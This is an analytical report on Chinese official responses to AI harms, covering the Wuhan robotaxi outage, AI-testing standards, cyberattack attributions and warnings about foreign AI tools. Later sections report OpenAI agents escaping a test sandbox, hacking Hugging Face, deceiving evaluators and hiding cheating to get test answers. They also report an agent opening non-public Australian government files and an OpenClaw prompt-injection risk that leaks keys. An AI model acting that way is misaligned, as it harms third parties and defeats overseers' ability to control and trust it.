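On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026) said the failure affected at least 100 vehicles. Phoenix's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a Chinese review of the episode 100 days later, puts the number at about 80 to 100.

Some passengers opened the door and walked away. Others were stuck on elevated roads for almost two hours because they could not get effective help through the car's emergency button or phone, and traffic police had to rescue them. Phoenix also reports several rear-end collisions. Police said nobody had been injured, according to AP.

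Police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. Phoenix attributes the stoppage to lost communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made each car follow a "minimum-risk strategy" and stop where it was. A hundred cars stopping at once can block a city's main roads, though the strategy may be sensible for a single faulty car. Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

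#### What officials said and did

Apollo Go stopped taking orders in Wuhan the next day. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said officials were investigating and pressing the company to fix the problems, and the bureau promised to publish the findings.

At a meeting on 14 April, divisions of the central government's industry, public security and transport ministries announced a nationwide "self-inspection and rectification" campaign, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Wang and Woo report that the meeting followed the Wuhan outage. The ministries also asked for better emergency response and planned to have the technology assessed at national, local and company level, Internet Info Agency (2026) reports. They framed these measures in terms of road safety.

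Regulators also took the stronger, unannounced step of suspending new permits for the most automated vehicles, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star and based on unnamed sources. The suspension prevented companies from expanding their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. It also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, though both said their existing services were running normally.

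The freeze did not last long. By July, regulators were issuing permits again in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. In August, some Wuhan residents could again order an Apollo Go car in the suburbs, where traffic is lighter. FintecDaily describes this as a limited trial, and users in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

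#### An earlier freeze without a failure

In 2024 residents of Wuhan had protested against the same robotaxis because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. The Star reports that regulators froze approvals late that year to "calm public sentiment" and resumed them in early 2025.

Officials slowed a lawful business because people were angry about its effect on jobs. Safety does not explain the freeze, because the cars had not broken down. The main weakness of the evidence is that the stated motive comes from a news report, not a published government decision.

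### Testing four explanations

Four features of an AI harm might explain when officials see it as a threat to stability: political content, potential to alarm or anger the public, rapid spread online, and damage to critical systems. In the table below, political content means criticism of the Party, its leaders or the political system.

| Case | Reported response | Political content | Public alarm or anger | Rapid spread | Damage to critical systems |
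|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake train crash, 2023 | Criminal coercive measures | No | Likely | Limited | No |
| Chatbot claims about iFlytek, May 2023 | Company threatened legal action | No | Some | Yes | No |
| Tablet essay on Mao, October 2023 | Company punished supplier and staff | Yes | Some | Yes | No |
| Fake landslide, January 2024 | Administrative penalty | No | Likely | Unclear | No |
| Robotaxi protests, 2024 | Permit freeze | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
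| Buried boy, January 2025 | Administrative detention | No | Likely | Yes | No |
| Fake war and disaster reports, March 2026 | Warnings, deletions and penalties | Unclear | Likely | Unclear | No |
| Wuhan outage, March 2026 | National inspection and permit freeze | No | Likely | Unclear | Main roads blocked |
| Fake suicide picture, April 2026 | Detention | No | No | No | Police search wasted |
| Fake floods, July 2026 | 4 detained, 23 penalized | No | Yes | Unclear | Emergency work disrupted |
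| Fake exam stories, July 2026 | Detention | No | Likely | Yes | No |

Political content explains few of these responses. Police detained people over floods, exam results and an earthquake picture, and regulators twice froze robotaxi permits. None of these cases involved criticism of the Party. The essay about Mao was the most political text on the list, but it led to no reported official action. However, the public record probably understates political cases. Police can publicize a case about a false flood to warn others, but publicizing a banned political text would draw attention to it.

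A disaster rumour could still be political in the doctrine's broader sense, because people might blame officials for the deaths. But almost any bad news could meet that definition, so it wouldn't help predict which cases officials will treat as a threat.

The explanation that fits the most cases is that Beijing treats a harm as a threat to stability when it could alarm or anger the public. The 2024 permit freeze is the best evidence for this, since no AI system had failed and officials responded after the protests. The fake suicide picture counts against it, because the man was trying to frighten only his wife. So do the two iFlytek cases, in which public concern moved the share price but led to no reported action by the authorities.

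This explanation is also easy to overuse, because after police detain someone, one can always say that the public might have become angry. For most of the rumours, the available reports include no independent measure of how people felt before the police acted.

Speed of spread did not decide how harshly the authorities responded. The earthquake picture attracted tens of thousands of shares, comments and likes but led to administrative detention under a law for minor offences, while the train-crash story led to criminal measures after only 15,000 views. The use of 21 accounts may have made the train-crash case look more organized, and police may have wanted to make an example of someone under the new deepfake rules. Spread also doesn't explain the response to the fake suicide picture, which was not reported to have spread online.

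Speed probably matters more when combined with emotion, as Chen's whirlpool image suggests. The privacy accusations against iFlytek went viral, but they mainly threatened one company and its shareholders. A false report of a coming flood can make thousands of people leave home within an hour, leaving officials little time to correct it.

Damage to critical systems is the factor with the least evidence for or against it. The Wuhan outage blocked main roads, and the flood fakes interfered with emergency work, but most of the other cases damaged no important system. No case here involved a faulty AI system shutting down a power grid or a bank. Chen's 2023 warning about infrastructure concerned attacks from abroad, so it doesn't settle how officials would treat an accident at home.

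### Which outputs count as harmful?

Political content plays a much larger part in the rules for testing AI models before anything goes wrong. The main standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is translated into English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It is mainly for generative AI services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning services that could influence what many people think or do.

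An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". They begin with incitement to subvert state power, followed by harm to national security and incitement that undermines national unity or social stability. Terrorism, pornography and false information come later in the group.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health.
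- Five concern commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of other people, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medicine and finance.

The testing rules also suggest that political risks matter most, which the order alone does not prove. Developers should have a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding banned content, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The appendix sets no minimum for the other three groups. It also recommends at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the rest. Developers should update the keywords every week and the questions every month.

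Under these rules, chatbot output that encouraged people to overthrow the government would count as harmful even if nobody believed it. Output that recommended a lethal dose would also count as harmful, because it would endanger health. The same answer could also count as grossly inaccurate if it came from a medical service. All providers must try to reduce errors, but the standard gives them far more detailed instructions for finding forbidden content.

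A second set should contain at least 500 questions that the model must answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. To pass, a developer therefore needs a model that discusses these subjects in an acceptable way rather than refusing every sensitive question.

The standard requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks, but it sets no point at which a single failure becomes a public incident. A model that insulted Mao in one of 1,000 sampled answers could still pass easily. But if a parent saw that answer on a child's tablet and posted a photograph, the developer could face the kind of trouble that iFlytek did.

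The standard is only recommended, but regulators can use it when they register and test AI services. In its introduction, CSET questions how far anyone can enforce the standard's stricter requirements while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and updating their models quickly.

### How the 2026 policy handles failures by agents

In their May 2026 policy on AI agents, the CAC and two economic agencies deal with most failures through ordinary regulation. The English text appears in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

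The policy divides decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make by itself. A company might let an agent compare suppliers freely, require permission before it places an order, and never let it sign a contract. If the agent signed one anyway, investigators would have a rule for judging the failure. The agencies also want reliable records of what agents do in important uses, possibly kept with blockchain technology, so that people can trace mistakes.

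In sensitive sectors, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the sector's own regulator decide where companies may use AI agents, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies rely mainly on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow platform rules. The agencies support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

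If an office agent deleted a customer's files, its developer would probably investigate, fix the fault and report it. If a hospital's agent repeatedly recommended the wrong treatment, regulators could order a recall, much as they would for a faulty medical device. The agencies also encourage industry bodies to give companies credit ratings and to discipline those that conceal defects.

According to China Policy, the lawyer Wang Xinrui expects narrow "small-incision" laws to deal with typical risks as AI agents develop. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts consider catastrophic scenarios exaggerated because people can limit an agent's computing power, money and permissions, or shut it down.

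The policy treats some failures as more than routine, and the agencies also want early warning and rapid intervention to prevent "systemic" risks, which could arise if thousands of connected agents made the same mistake. The sandbox breach by Kimi K3, which Thorbecke also mentions, is a poor guide to how officials would respond if an agent harmed the public.

### Are most AI harms consumer, traffic or fraud matters?

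A rival view is that Chinese officials handle most AI harms much as officials elsewhere would, as matters of consumer protection, traffic safety or fraud. On this view, focusing on stability gives too much weight to a few unusual cases.

A lot of evidence supports this. The Hangzhou court that heard China's first AI hallucination case treated it as a service dispute. The agent policy lists online fraud alongside privacy violations and automated attacks as misuse that regulators should prevent. Even the rumour cases look fairly ordinary. Many countries punish false alarms that send rescuers to the wrong place, and this explains the detention over the fake suicide picture better than any of the four features in the table.

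The authorities' public response to the Wuhan outage also supports the rival view. Traffic police freed the passengers, the transport bureau investigated, and ministries ordered safety checks. The outage was apparently caused by a loss of communication. Phoenix reports that a draft mandatory standard completed in June would provide a technical remedy by requiring self-driving systems to handle such a loss safely by themselves.

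The 2026 permit freeze fits either view. A cautious safety regulator might stop all robotaxi companies from expanding until it knew whether other companies' cars had the same weakness as Baidu's. But The Star reports that Beijing was also weighing public resentment over jobs lost to AI, which would be a reason to slow the whole industry even if only Baidu's cars were faulty.

A similar failure in the United States led to a weaker response. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) compares the Wuhan failure with one in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo robotaxis blocked roads and emergency vehicles during a power failure. City officials complained and Waymo updated its software, but no federal regulation followed. Beijing may have acted more forcefully partly because it controls permits nationally, while the United States has no federal law on the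 safety of self-driving vehicles.

The rival view can't easily explain the 2024 freeze. No passenger had been hurt or cheated, and the approvals stopped because of protests. It also doesn't explain the detention over fake exam stories well, unless the stories were part of a fraud, and nothing in the OECD summary suggests they were.

Beijing normally responds to a domestic AI harm with ordinary regulation, and may also treat it as a stability concern when the public reacts. No new agency has to take over. In Wuhan, the police rescued passengers from stalled cars, and the same force would have dealt with any protest over the cars.

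## When does Beijing treat harm from a foreign AI model as a hostile act?

Beijing has called AI-assisted harm a hostile act when officials blamed a foreign government for a deliberate attack. In the clearest example, from 2025, it accused American intelligence agents of attacking the Asian Winter Games, possibly with AI's help. When Chinese agencies have found risks in foreign AI products, they have warned users or questioned the manufacturer. As of early December 2026, there is no known case of Beijing calling an unintended failure of a foreign AI model a hostile act.

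### How a technical finding becomes an accusation

A computer log can show that a machine in another country tried to enter a Chinese network, but not who was using the machine or why. Chinese agencies and companies decide that in several steps, and they took every step in the Asian Winter Games case.

| Step | Who takes it | What they did after the Games |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Network operators and private security companies | Recorded suspicious traffic and blocked its sources |
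| Technical report | National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center | Published the number of attacks and the countries they came from |
| Attribution | The virus centre, security companies and police | First suspected the US government, then named an intelligence unit and three people |
| Legal response | Police | Issued a wanted notice with a reward |
| Diplomatic response | Foreign ministry | Expressed concern, then condemned the US government |

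Officials can stop after any step. If they publish a technical report without naming who was responsible, companies can repair their systems and no foreign government has to answer for the incident. Once police name a foreign agency, the foreign ministry can hardly treat the incident as a software problem.

Other bodies handle different kinds of cases. The CAC can summon a company, and the industry ministry has a database of software flaws. The national network emergency team (CNCERT), which is separate from the virus centre, issues alerts about unsafe software but has also accused American intelligence agencies of attacking Chinese technology firms.

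The virus centre and the police, not the Ministry of State Security (MSS), made the public accusations over the Games. The MSS may have helped without saying so. Its most visible role with foreign AI tools has been to warn their users.

### The Asian Winter Games accusation

Harbin, the capital of the northeastern province of Heilongjiang, hosted the Asian Winter Games from 7 to 14 February 2025. On 3 April the virus centre reported 270,167 attacks from abroad on the Games' information systems between 26 January and 14 February, according to Global Times' *External forces attack China's critical network infrastructure during 9th Asian Winter Games* (2025). About 63 percent came from American internet addresses. The centre also counted tens of millions of attacks on critical networks elsewhere in the province.

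Attackers most often targeted three systems, which published event information, managed arrivals and departures, and handled payment cards. Du Zhenhua, an engineer at the centre, said the attackers wanted to steal confidential information and disrupt the Games. In CCTV+'s *China reports foreign cyberattacks on Asian Winter Games computer systems* (2025), a Harbin police official promised to trace the attackers and said the centre had handed over its data.

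On 15 April Harbin police offered a reward for three people they said worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks* (Yuan, 2025) reports that investigators traced the cyberattacks to the NSA's Office of Tailored Access Operations, a hacking unit, and accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of taking part.

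The virus centre itself wrote that the attacks had no serious impact on the Games. Officials needed a culprit and a purpose to call the attacks hostile, but they didn't need major damage.

#### How strong is the evidence?

The published evidence shows that someone probed the systems, but it is much weaker on who did it. The traffic included port scans, in which a program checks which services a computer offers to the outside world. Criminals and security researchers scan the internet all the time, so a large number of scans isn't a sign of a government operation.

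Most of the addresses the security team blocked belonged to DigitalOcean, a cloud company whose servers anyone can rent. The Netherlands was the largest source of attacks on the province's critical networks, with 37.98 million, compared with 11.79 million from the United States. Du said this was consistent with American intelligence agencies using European servers as cover. Spies do hide behind rented servers, but the addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible if both American and Dutch ones count as signs of American involvement.

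The virus centre also based its conclusion on the attackers' methods, working hours, time zone and language. It "highly suspected" a connection to the US government, a more cautious claim than the one police made twelve days later. Neither Yuan's report nor *Three NSA agents wanted by Harbin Police over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025) explains how police obtained the three names.

The evidence against the universities seems especially thin. Investigators found addresses from their networks among the sources of the attacks, and Yuan adds that both universities have official ties to the NSA, such as accredited cybersecurity courses. But a hacked computer on either campus could have produced the same traffic.

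The Record's *China accuses NSA of launching cyberattacks on Asian Winter Games* says China went further than usual by naming individuals. It adds that China typically doesn't publish technical details with such accusations, which makes outsiders suspicious of them. The motive is unclear. AP's report, carried by Fortune (2025), suggests only that the attackers might have expected China to relax some internet controls during the Games.

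The accusation could still be true. The NSA does hack foreign networks, and Du cited the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, as proof, but those documents don't connect the agency to Harbin.

#### Did the attackers use AI agents?

The AI claim comes mainly from Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company that took part in the investigation. Zhou told China Daily that AI had clearly generated some of the attack code, and that the attackers had used AI to plan their tools, look for flaws and monitor traffic. He said they could use AI agents to create large numbers of "digital hackers" that probed many targets faster than people could.

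In Cui's article, Zhou doesn't name a model or explain how investigators recognized the code as AI-generated. Zhou's company also sells protection against cyberattacks, so it benefits when customers take new threats seriously.

It is unclear whether the police endorsed the claim. Cui's opening sentence attributes to them the claim that an attack was "most likely assisted by artificial intelligence". But AI doesn't appear in Yuan's account of the police statement, Global Times' account of the virus centre's report or the foreign ministry's published remarks.

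Even if Zhou is right, the AI did what its users wanted. Police accused three people and an intelligence unit, and could have made the same accusation if human programmers had written every line of code. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a model that attacked a Chinese network without instructions.

#### From "grave concern" to condemnation

China's foreign ministry changed its language as the attribution became firmer. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Concerning Cyber Attacks from Abroad* (3 April 2025), spokesperson Guo Jiakun expressed "grave concern" and called the United States and some of its allies the main source of the attacks, but did not say that the US government had carried them out.

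After the police announcement on 15 April, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian condemned the US government for the attacks, which he called "egregious", and said that China had raised the matter with Washington (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on April 15, 2025*, 2025).

The date was politically useful. It was China's tenth National Security Education Day, when officials teach the public about threats to the country. DW's *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games* (2025) notes that China and the United States were sliding into a trade war. Du had already called the virus centre's report the strongest rebuttal to American claims about Chinese hacking. None of this shows that police invented the case. Politics explains the choice of day, and perhaps the publicity, better than it explains why investigators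 blamed the NSA.

### The Nvidia summons

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the American company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The H20 is hardware for running AI models, not a model. But if a foreign government could switch off such chips remotely, it could stop the Chinese AI services that depend on them.

The CAC wanted Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks, meaning hidden ways to track or control the chips, and to hand over supporting documents. As evidence, it said in a statement quoted by TRT World that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

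Neither point shows that the H20 contained a backdoor. A lawmaker may want a tracking feature in future chips because current chips lack one. Nvidia told Chinese media that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control.

The official response was also milder than in the Harbin case. The CAC cited China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, but Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The CAC raised a suspicion about a product and gave Nvidia a chance to answer, but did not accuse the company or the US government of an attack.

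The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume, according to CTV News. George Chen adds in *For Nvidia* that it came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm. Officials may have wanted bargaining power or a reason for Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But a regulator that really feared a backdoor would also have acted then, because the chips were about to arrive in large numbers.

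### Warnings about foreign AI tools

Three warnings from 2026 concern ordinary users of AI tools. In each, officials described a danger to data without accusing a foreign government of an attack.

#### Relay services

Companies such as Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so some Chinese developers use them through "relay" services, which pass a user's questions to a foreign model and send back the answers. The relay operators can read everything that goes through, including company code and passwords.

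On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security (MSS) warned developers about relay services for foreign AI models. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that the ministry was worried about leaks, backdoors and illicit trade in data on these grey-market platforms. A user's data could be sold even if the foreign model worked perfectly.

The warning fits Chen Yixin's complaint that Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products. The MSS worries even about accidental leaks, because a foreign intelligence agency might later obtain the data. This reasoning makes careless use a national security problem without implying that the foreign developer is an attacker.

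#### Claude Code

One month later, on 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database said that Claude Code, the American company Anthropic's tool for writing and checking software, contained a backdoor. The agency, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, called the risk a "severe threat" and warned that the tool could send users' locations and identifying information to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*.

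This warning was more specific than the Nvidia summons. The database listed the affected versions, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, which Anthropic had released between April and June. The two sides also disagree less about the facts. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* reports that Anthropic described the code as an anti-abuse measure meant to identify people using the tool without permission, unauthorized resellers and attempts to copy Claude's abilities. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) adds that Anthropic said it had never authorized people in China to use the tool.

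The dispute is mainly about whether Anthropic had a legitimate reason to collect the information. A Chinese programmer might reasonably object to a tool that secretly reports where its user is, and Anthropic might just as reasonably object that the programmer was breaking its terms of use. The code did what Anthropic had designed it to do, so this wasn't an AI failure.

The database advised users to uninstall the affected versions or update to one without the code, and told organizations to watch their networks for leaks. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had already told employees that it would ban the tool. The advice to update suggests that the officials responsible for it did not think Anthropic was attacking China on behalf of the US government.

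#### OpenClaw

CNCERT gave a more technical warning about OpenClaw, the open-source agent nicknamed "Lobster". On 10 March 2026 it called the agent's default security settings "extremely fragile", according to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026). The World Internet Conference (2026) explains that an attacker could hide instructions in a web page to trick the agent into revealing a user's system keys. CNCERT recommended tightening network controls, checking plug-ins carefully and installing security updates promptly.

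The OpenClaw case is the closest of the three to an unintended failure, because the agent could harm its own user. CNCERT treated it as a problem of unsafe settings. Chinese cloud companies were offering to install OpenClaw with one click, so blaming a foreign enemy would have raised questions about those companies' judgement.

Only fourteen months earlier, CNCERT had accused American intelligence agencies of hacking. Its staff can evidently tell a dangerous product from an attack, at least when nobody has yet suffered serious harm.

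### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they had told the US government first.

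The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They wrote that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the Trump administration as working together to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

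English-language news coverage up to 6 December turned up no official Chinese response, though officials may have commented in Chinese.

A Chinese security official could worry that any Chinese banks or ministries using the affected cryptography may be exposed until they replace it. The official could also worry that the United States, China's main rival, learned of the weaknesses before any other government, and that the disclosures went to the NSA, the agency that Harbin police accused in 2025. The NSA also has influence over models that the public has never seen. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's role to a secret regulatory regime. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the same reporting and adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

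But the evidence also supports a defensive explanation. The NSA urged people to upgrade, which helps anyone who follows the advice, including people in China. A government that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to keep them secret. The delay in publishing details protects both Chinese and American systems from criminals, although it doesn't protect Chinese systems from the NSA.

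The models did not malfunction, and nobody has reported an attack that used the weaknesses. But if a Chinese bank later lost data because someone broke its encryption, investigators would already have a suspect. The early disclosure to Washington would make an accusation easier to believe, even if a criminal group had found the same weakness on its own.

### Which conditions seem to matter?

| Case | Harm in China | Alleged role of a foreign government | Official response |
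|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Winter Games, 2025 | No serious impact on the Games | The NSA carried out the attacks | Wanted notice and condemnation |
| Nvidia chips, 2025 | None reported | US lawmakers wanted tracking features | Summons |
| OpenClaw, March 2026 | Possible theft of keys and data | None | Technical advice |
| Relay services, June 2026 | Leaks and trade in data | None reported | Public warning |
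| Claude Code, July 2026 | Possible transfer of location and identity data | None reported | Advice to uninstall or update |
| Cryptography, December 2026 | None reported | The US government knew first | None found |

A plausible link to a foreign government seems to matter most. It separates the Games from the OpenClaw, relay and Claude Code warnings, which all also involved possible harm to people in China. The Nvidia case suggests that a link isn't enough, and officials probably also need an act that looks deliberate. The CAC pointed to American lawmakers, but could not point to anything that Nvidia or Washington had done with the chips.

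A Chinese victim is almost a requirement for Beijing to treat harm as a hostile act, because without one the Harbin police would have little to investigate. But the victim need not suffer much. The accusation over the Games rested on what the attackers had allegedly tried to do, even though the Games went ahead.

An accusation is more serious when the target is a critical system. Lin Jian said the attacks on Heilongjiang had endangered infrastructure, national defence, finance and citizens' personal information, among other things. An attempt to break into a power company's network is easier to present as an attack on the country than an attempt to break into an online shop's. It is also easier to treat as espionage under the Counter-Espionage Law, provided investigators can find a link to a spy organization.

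The role of political timing is harder to assess because almost any date in 2025 fell near a trade dispute, a negotiation or an official anniversary, so an observer can nearly always find a political reason for an announcement. Timing probably affects when officials speak and how forcefully. There is less evidence that it determines whether they see an event as hostile.

These conditions are inferences from a handful of cases, and only the Games case led to an open accusation against a state. That case met all four conditions, so we can't tell from it which ones officials require.

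An unintended failure might meet the same criteria. Suppose an American company's AI agent, running on a rented cloud server, starts looking for flaws in a Chinese power company's network, though nobody told it to. The power company would see American addresses, automated scans and AI-generated code, much like the evidence investigators cited in Harbin. Its logs wouldn't show whether a human had ordered the attack. OpenAI's agents have already behaved this way, breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, but that victim was not Chinese.

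### The case for expecting restraint

Chinese officials have also passed up chances to make accusations. In the September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin named Claude Mythos and another American model but did not allege that either had been used in an attack. A few days later Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, told a cybersecurity forum that AI-driven attacks were becoming more automated and harder to detect. In Yu Lin and Lai Qichun's account for the newspaper Economic Daily, Wang blamed no country.

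Beijing had diplomatic reasons to be careful. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump planned to meet on 24 September, with AI on the agenda. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) had reported in August that officials privately feared the closed American model, which China could not access. Accusing the United States of attacking China with it would have made cooperation on AI harder and might have strengthened American support for export controls.

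The foreign ministry showed similar caution on 14 September, when a reporter asked about an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for continued limits on chip sales to China. Speaking for the ministry, Guo Jiakun criticized "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" but said that all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

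Officials can also make an accusation without naming its target. In a September 2025 article, Chen accused "certain countries" of being the world's largest "hacker empire" and of attacking China's critical infrastructure (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). Du had used the same label for the United States in April, so Chinese readers would have known which country Chen meant. But Washington had no specific charge to answer, and Chinese diplomats could continue their talks.

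Officials may have alleged no attack with Mythos because they knew of none, so their silence is weak evidence of strategy. Martin reports that by mid-September 2026 the number of known software flaws had risen sharply, but cyberattacks had not risen in proportion.

Trade talks don't reliably prevent confrontation either, as the Nvidia summons shows. But the CAC could drop the matter once Nvidia had answered its questions, whereas Harbin police would find it much harder to withdraw a wanted notice for three named Americans. Officials who want to protect a negotiation can issue a summons or a technical warning and decide later whether to go further.

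## How does Beijing respond to AI accidents abroad and to foreign warnings about AI?

Chinese state media and experts have used AI accidents abroad to argue for open models, stronger oversight and international cooperation. Officials in Beijing accept that AI could escape human control, but they and state media have rejected American warnings that come with plans to hold China back. The main evidence is the Chinese response to two events in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another American company, and in September, leaders of American AI companies called for slower development.

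### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Without being told to, agents running on them escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, according to People's Daily Online's *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026), an article on the Party newspaper's Japanese-language site. According to the article, the models were trying to get the answers to their test. The independent evaluator METR later concluded that they seemed to be trying more to learn how OpenAI scored it.

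### July: an argument for open models

Chinese state media were most interested in how Hugging Face then analysed the attack. The company first asked leading American models to analyse the attack data, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own servers. It could do this because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

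People's Daily Online compared the attack to *The Terminator*, but said that a Chinese AI had helped to deal with it. The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, quoted Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who said the attack had exposed "structural flaws" in America's closed approach to AI (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*). Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, said that China and the United States could work together to monitor and respond to risks.

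The story came at a useful time for Beijing. Washington was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, and on 22 July an American official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing from an Anthropic model. The fact that an American company had needed a Chinese model in an emergency was a good argument against a ban. Chen and colleagues also quote the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian, who opposed "politicizing" technology, but Lin was responding to the Moonshot accusation. None of these July reports quotes a Chinese official on the attack.

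The argument for open models is partly right, because a security team that runs a model on its own servers doesn't need a foreign company's permission to study an attack. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report about some Americans' fears that such refusals could drive customers to Chinese companies.

But an attacker gets the same freedom from an open model, and TC260 itself warns that users can remove such a model's safeguards. The American models refused because of their safeguards, which a company could relax for verified security teams without publishing the model. Openness also would not have prevented the attack, which began when a test environment failed to contain the agents. Headlines credited GLM-5.2 with stopping or reining in the agent, but Hugging Face said it used the model to analyse data from the hack.

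### September: a case for regulators and diplomats

By September the attack had also become a case study. TC260's new safety framework probably alludes to it without naming either company.

On 21 September a United Nations scientific panel on AI published its first thematic brief, which reconstructed the attack and warned about losing human control. In China, 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) covered the brief and treated the attack as a problem for every country. It reported that the agents had set up communication between environments that were supposed to be separate, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating.

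Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University who had attended side events at the UN, said that demands for human control had become more concrete because experts now had real cases to investigate. Previously they had relied mainly on hypothetical scenarios.

Zeng Yi, an AI professor at Renmin University, argued that the agents had not meant to hurt anyone. In Zeng's view, AI systems learn unethical ways of solving problems from the internet, and developers haven't trained them well enough to reject those methods. Zeng blamed weak self-regulation by companies and gaps in government policy in the countries where such accidents happen. This implicitly criticizes the United States for poor supervision rather than hostile intent.

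The same coverage discussed an accident in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website for health insurance statistics in June without authorization and opened files that were not public. OpenAI did not notify Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public address. Liu Dian said that attacks on public services were more dangerous and gave the example of an agent disrupting a city's traffic lights. But the experts again called for better oversight and did not suggest that Washington was involved.

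青州广电 is a local broadcaster, so its report is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks, but better evidence of how prominent academics can discuss an American accident in Chinese media.

### The American call for a slowdown

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Kungfu Finance, a Chinese commentary account, reports that his two main reasons were that AI was beginning to help build better AI and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what groups of agents might do. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon agreed with the call.

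Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese news site, describes the plan's three steps:

1. AI companies accept safety assessments by outside evaluators.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries coordinate and adopt common safety standards.
3. Governments with different political systems, including China's, try to coordinate.

China would therefore join last and on unequal terms. Amodei argued that democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. To widen that lead, he wanted Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wanted it to prevent the theft of model weights and crack down on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger one's outputs.

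#### What the foreign ministry said

Guo Jiakun replied for the foreign ministry on 14 September, criticizing "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". The English wording, also used in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), sounds like a dismissal of AI risk. Xinhua's Chinese report uses a broader phrase, "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which could equally refer to claims that China is a threat.

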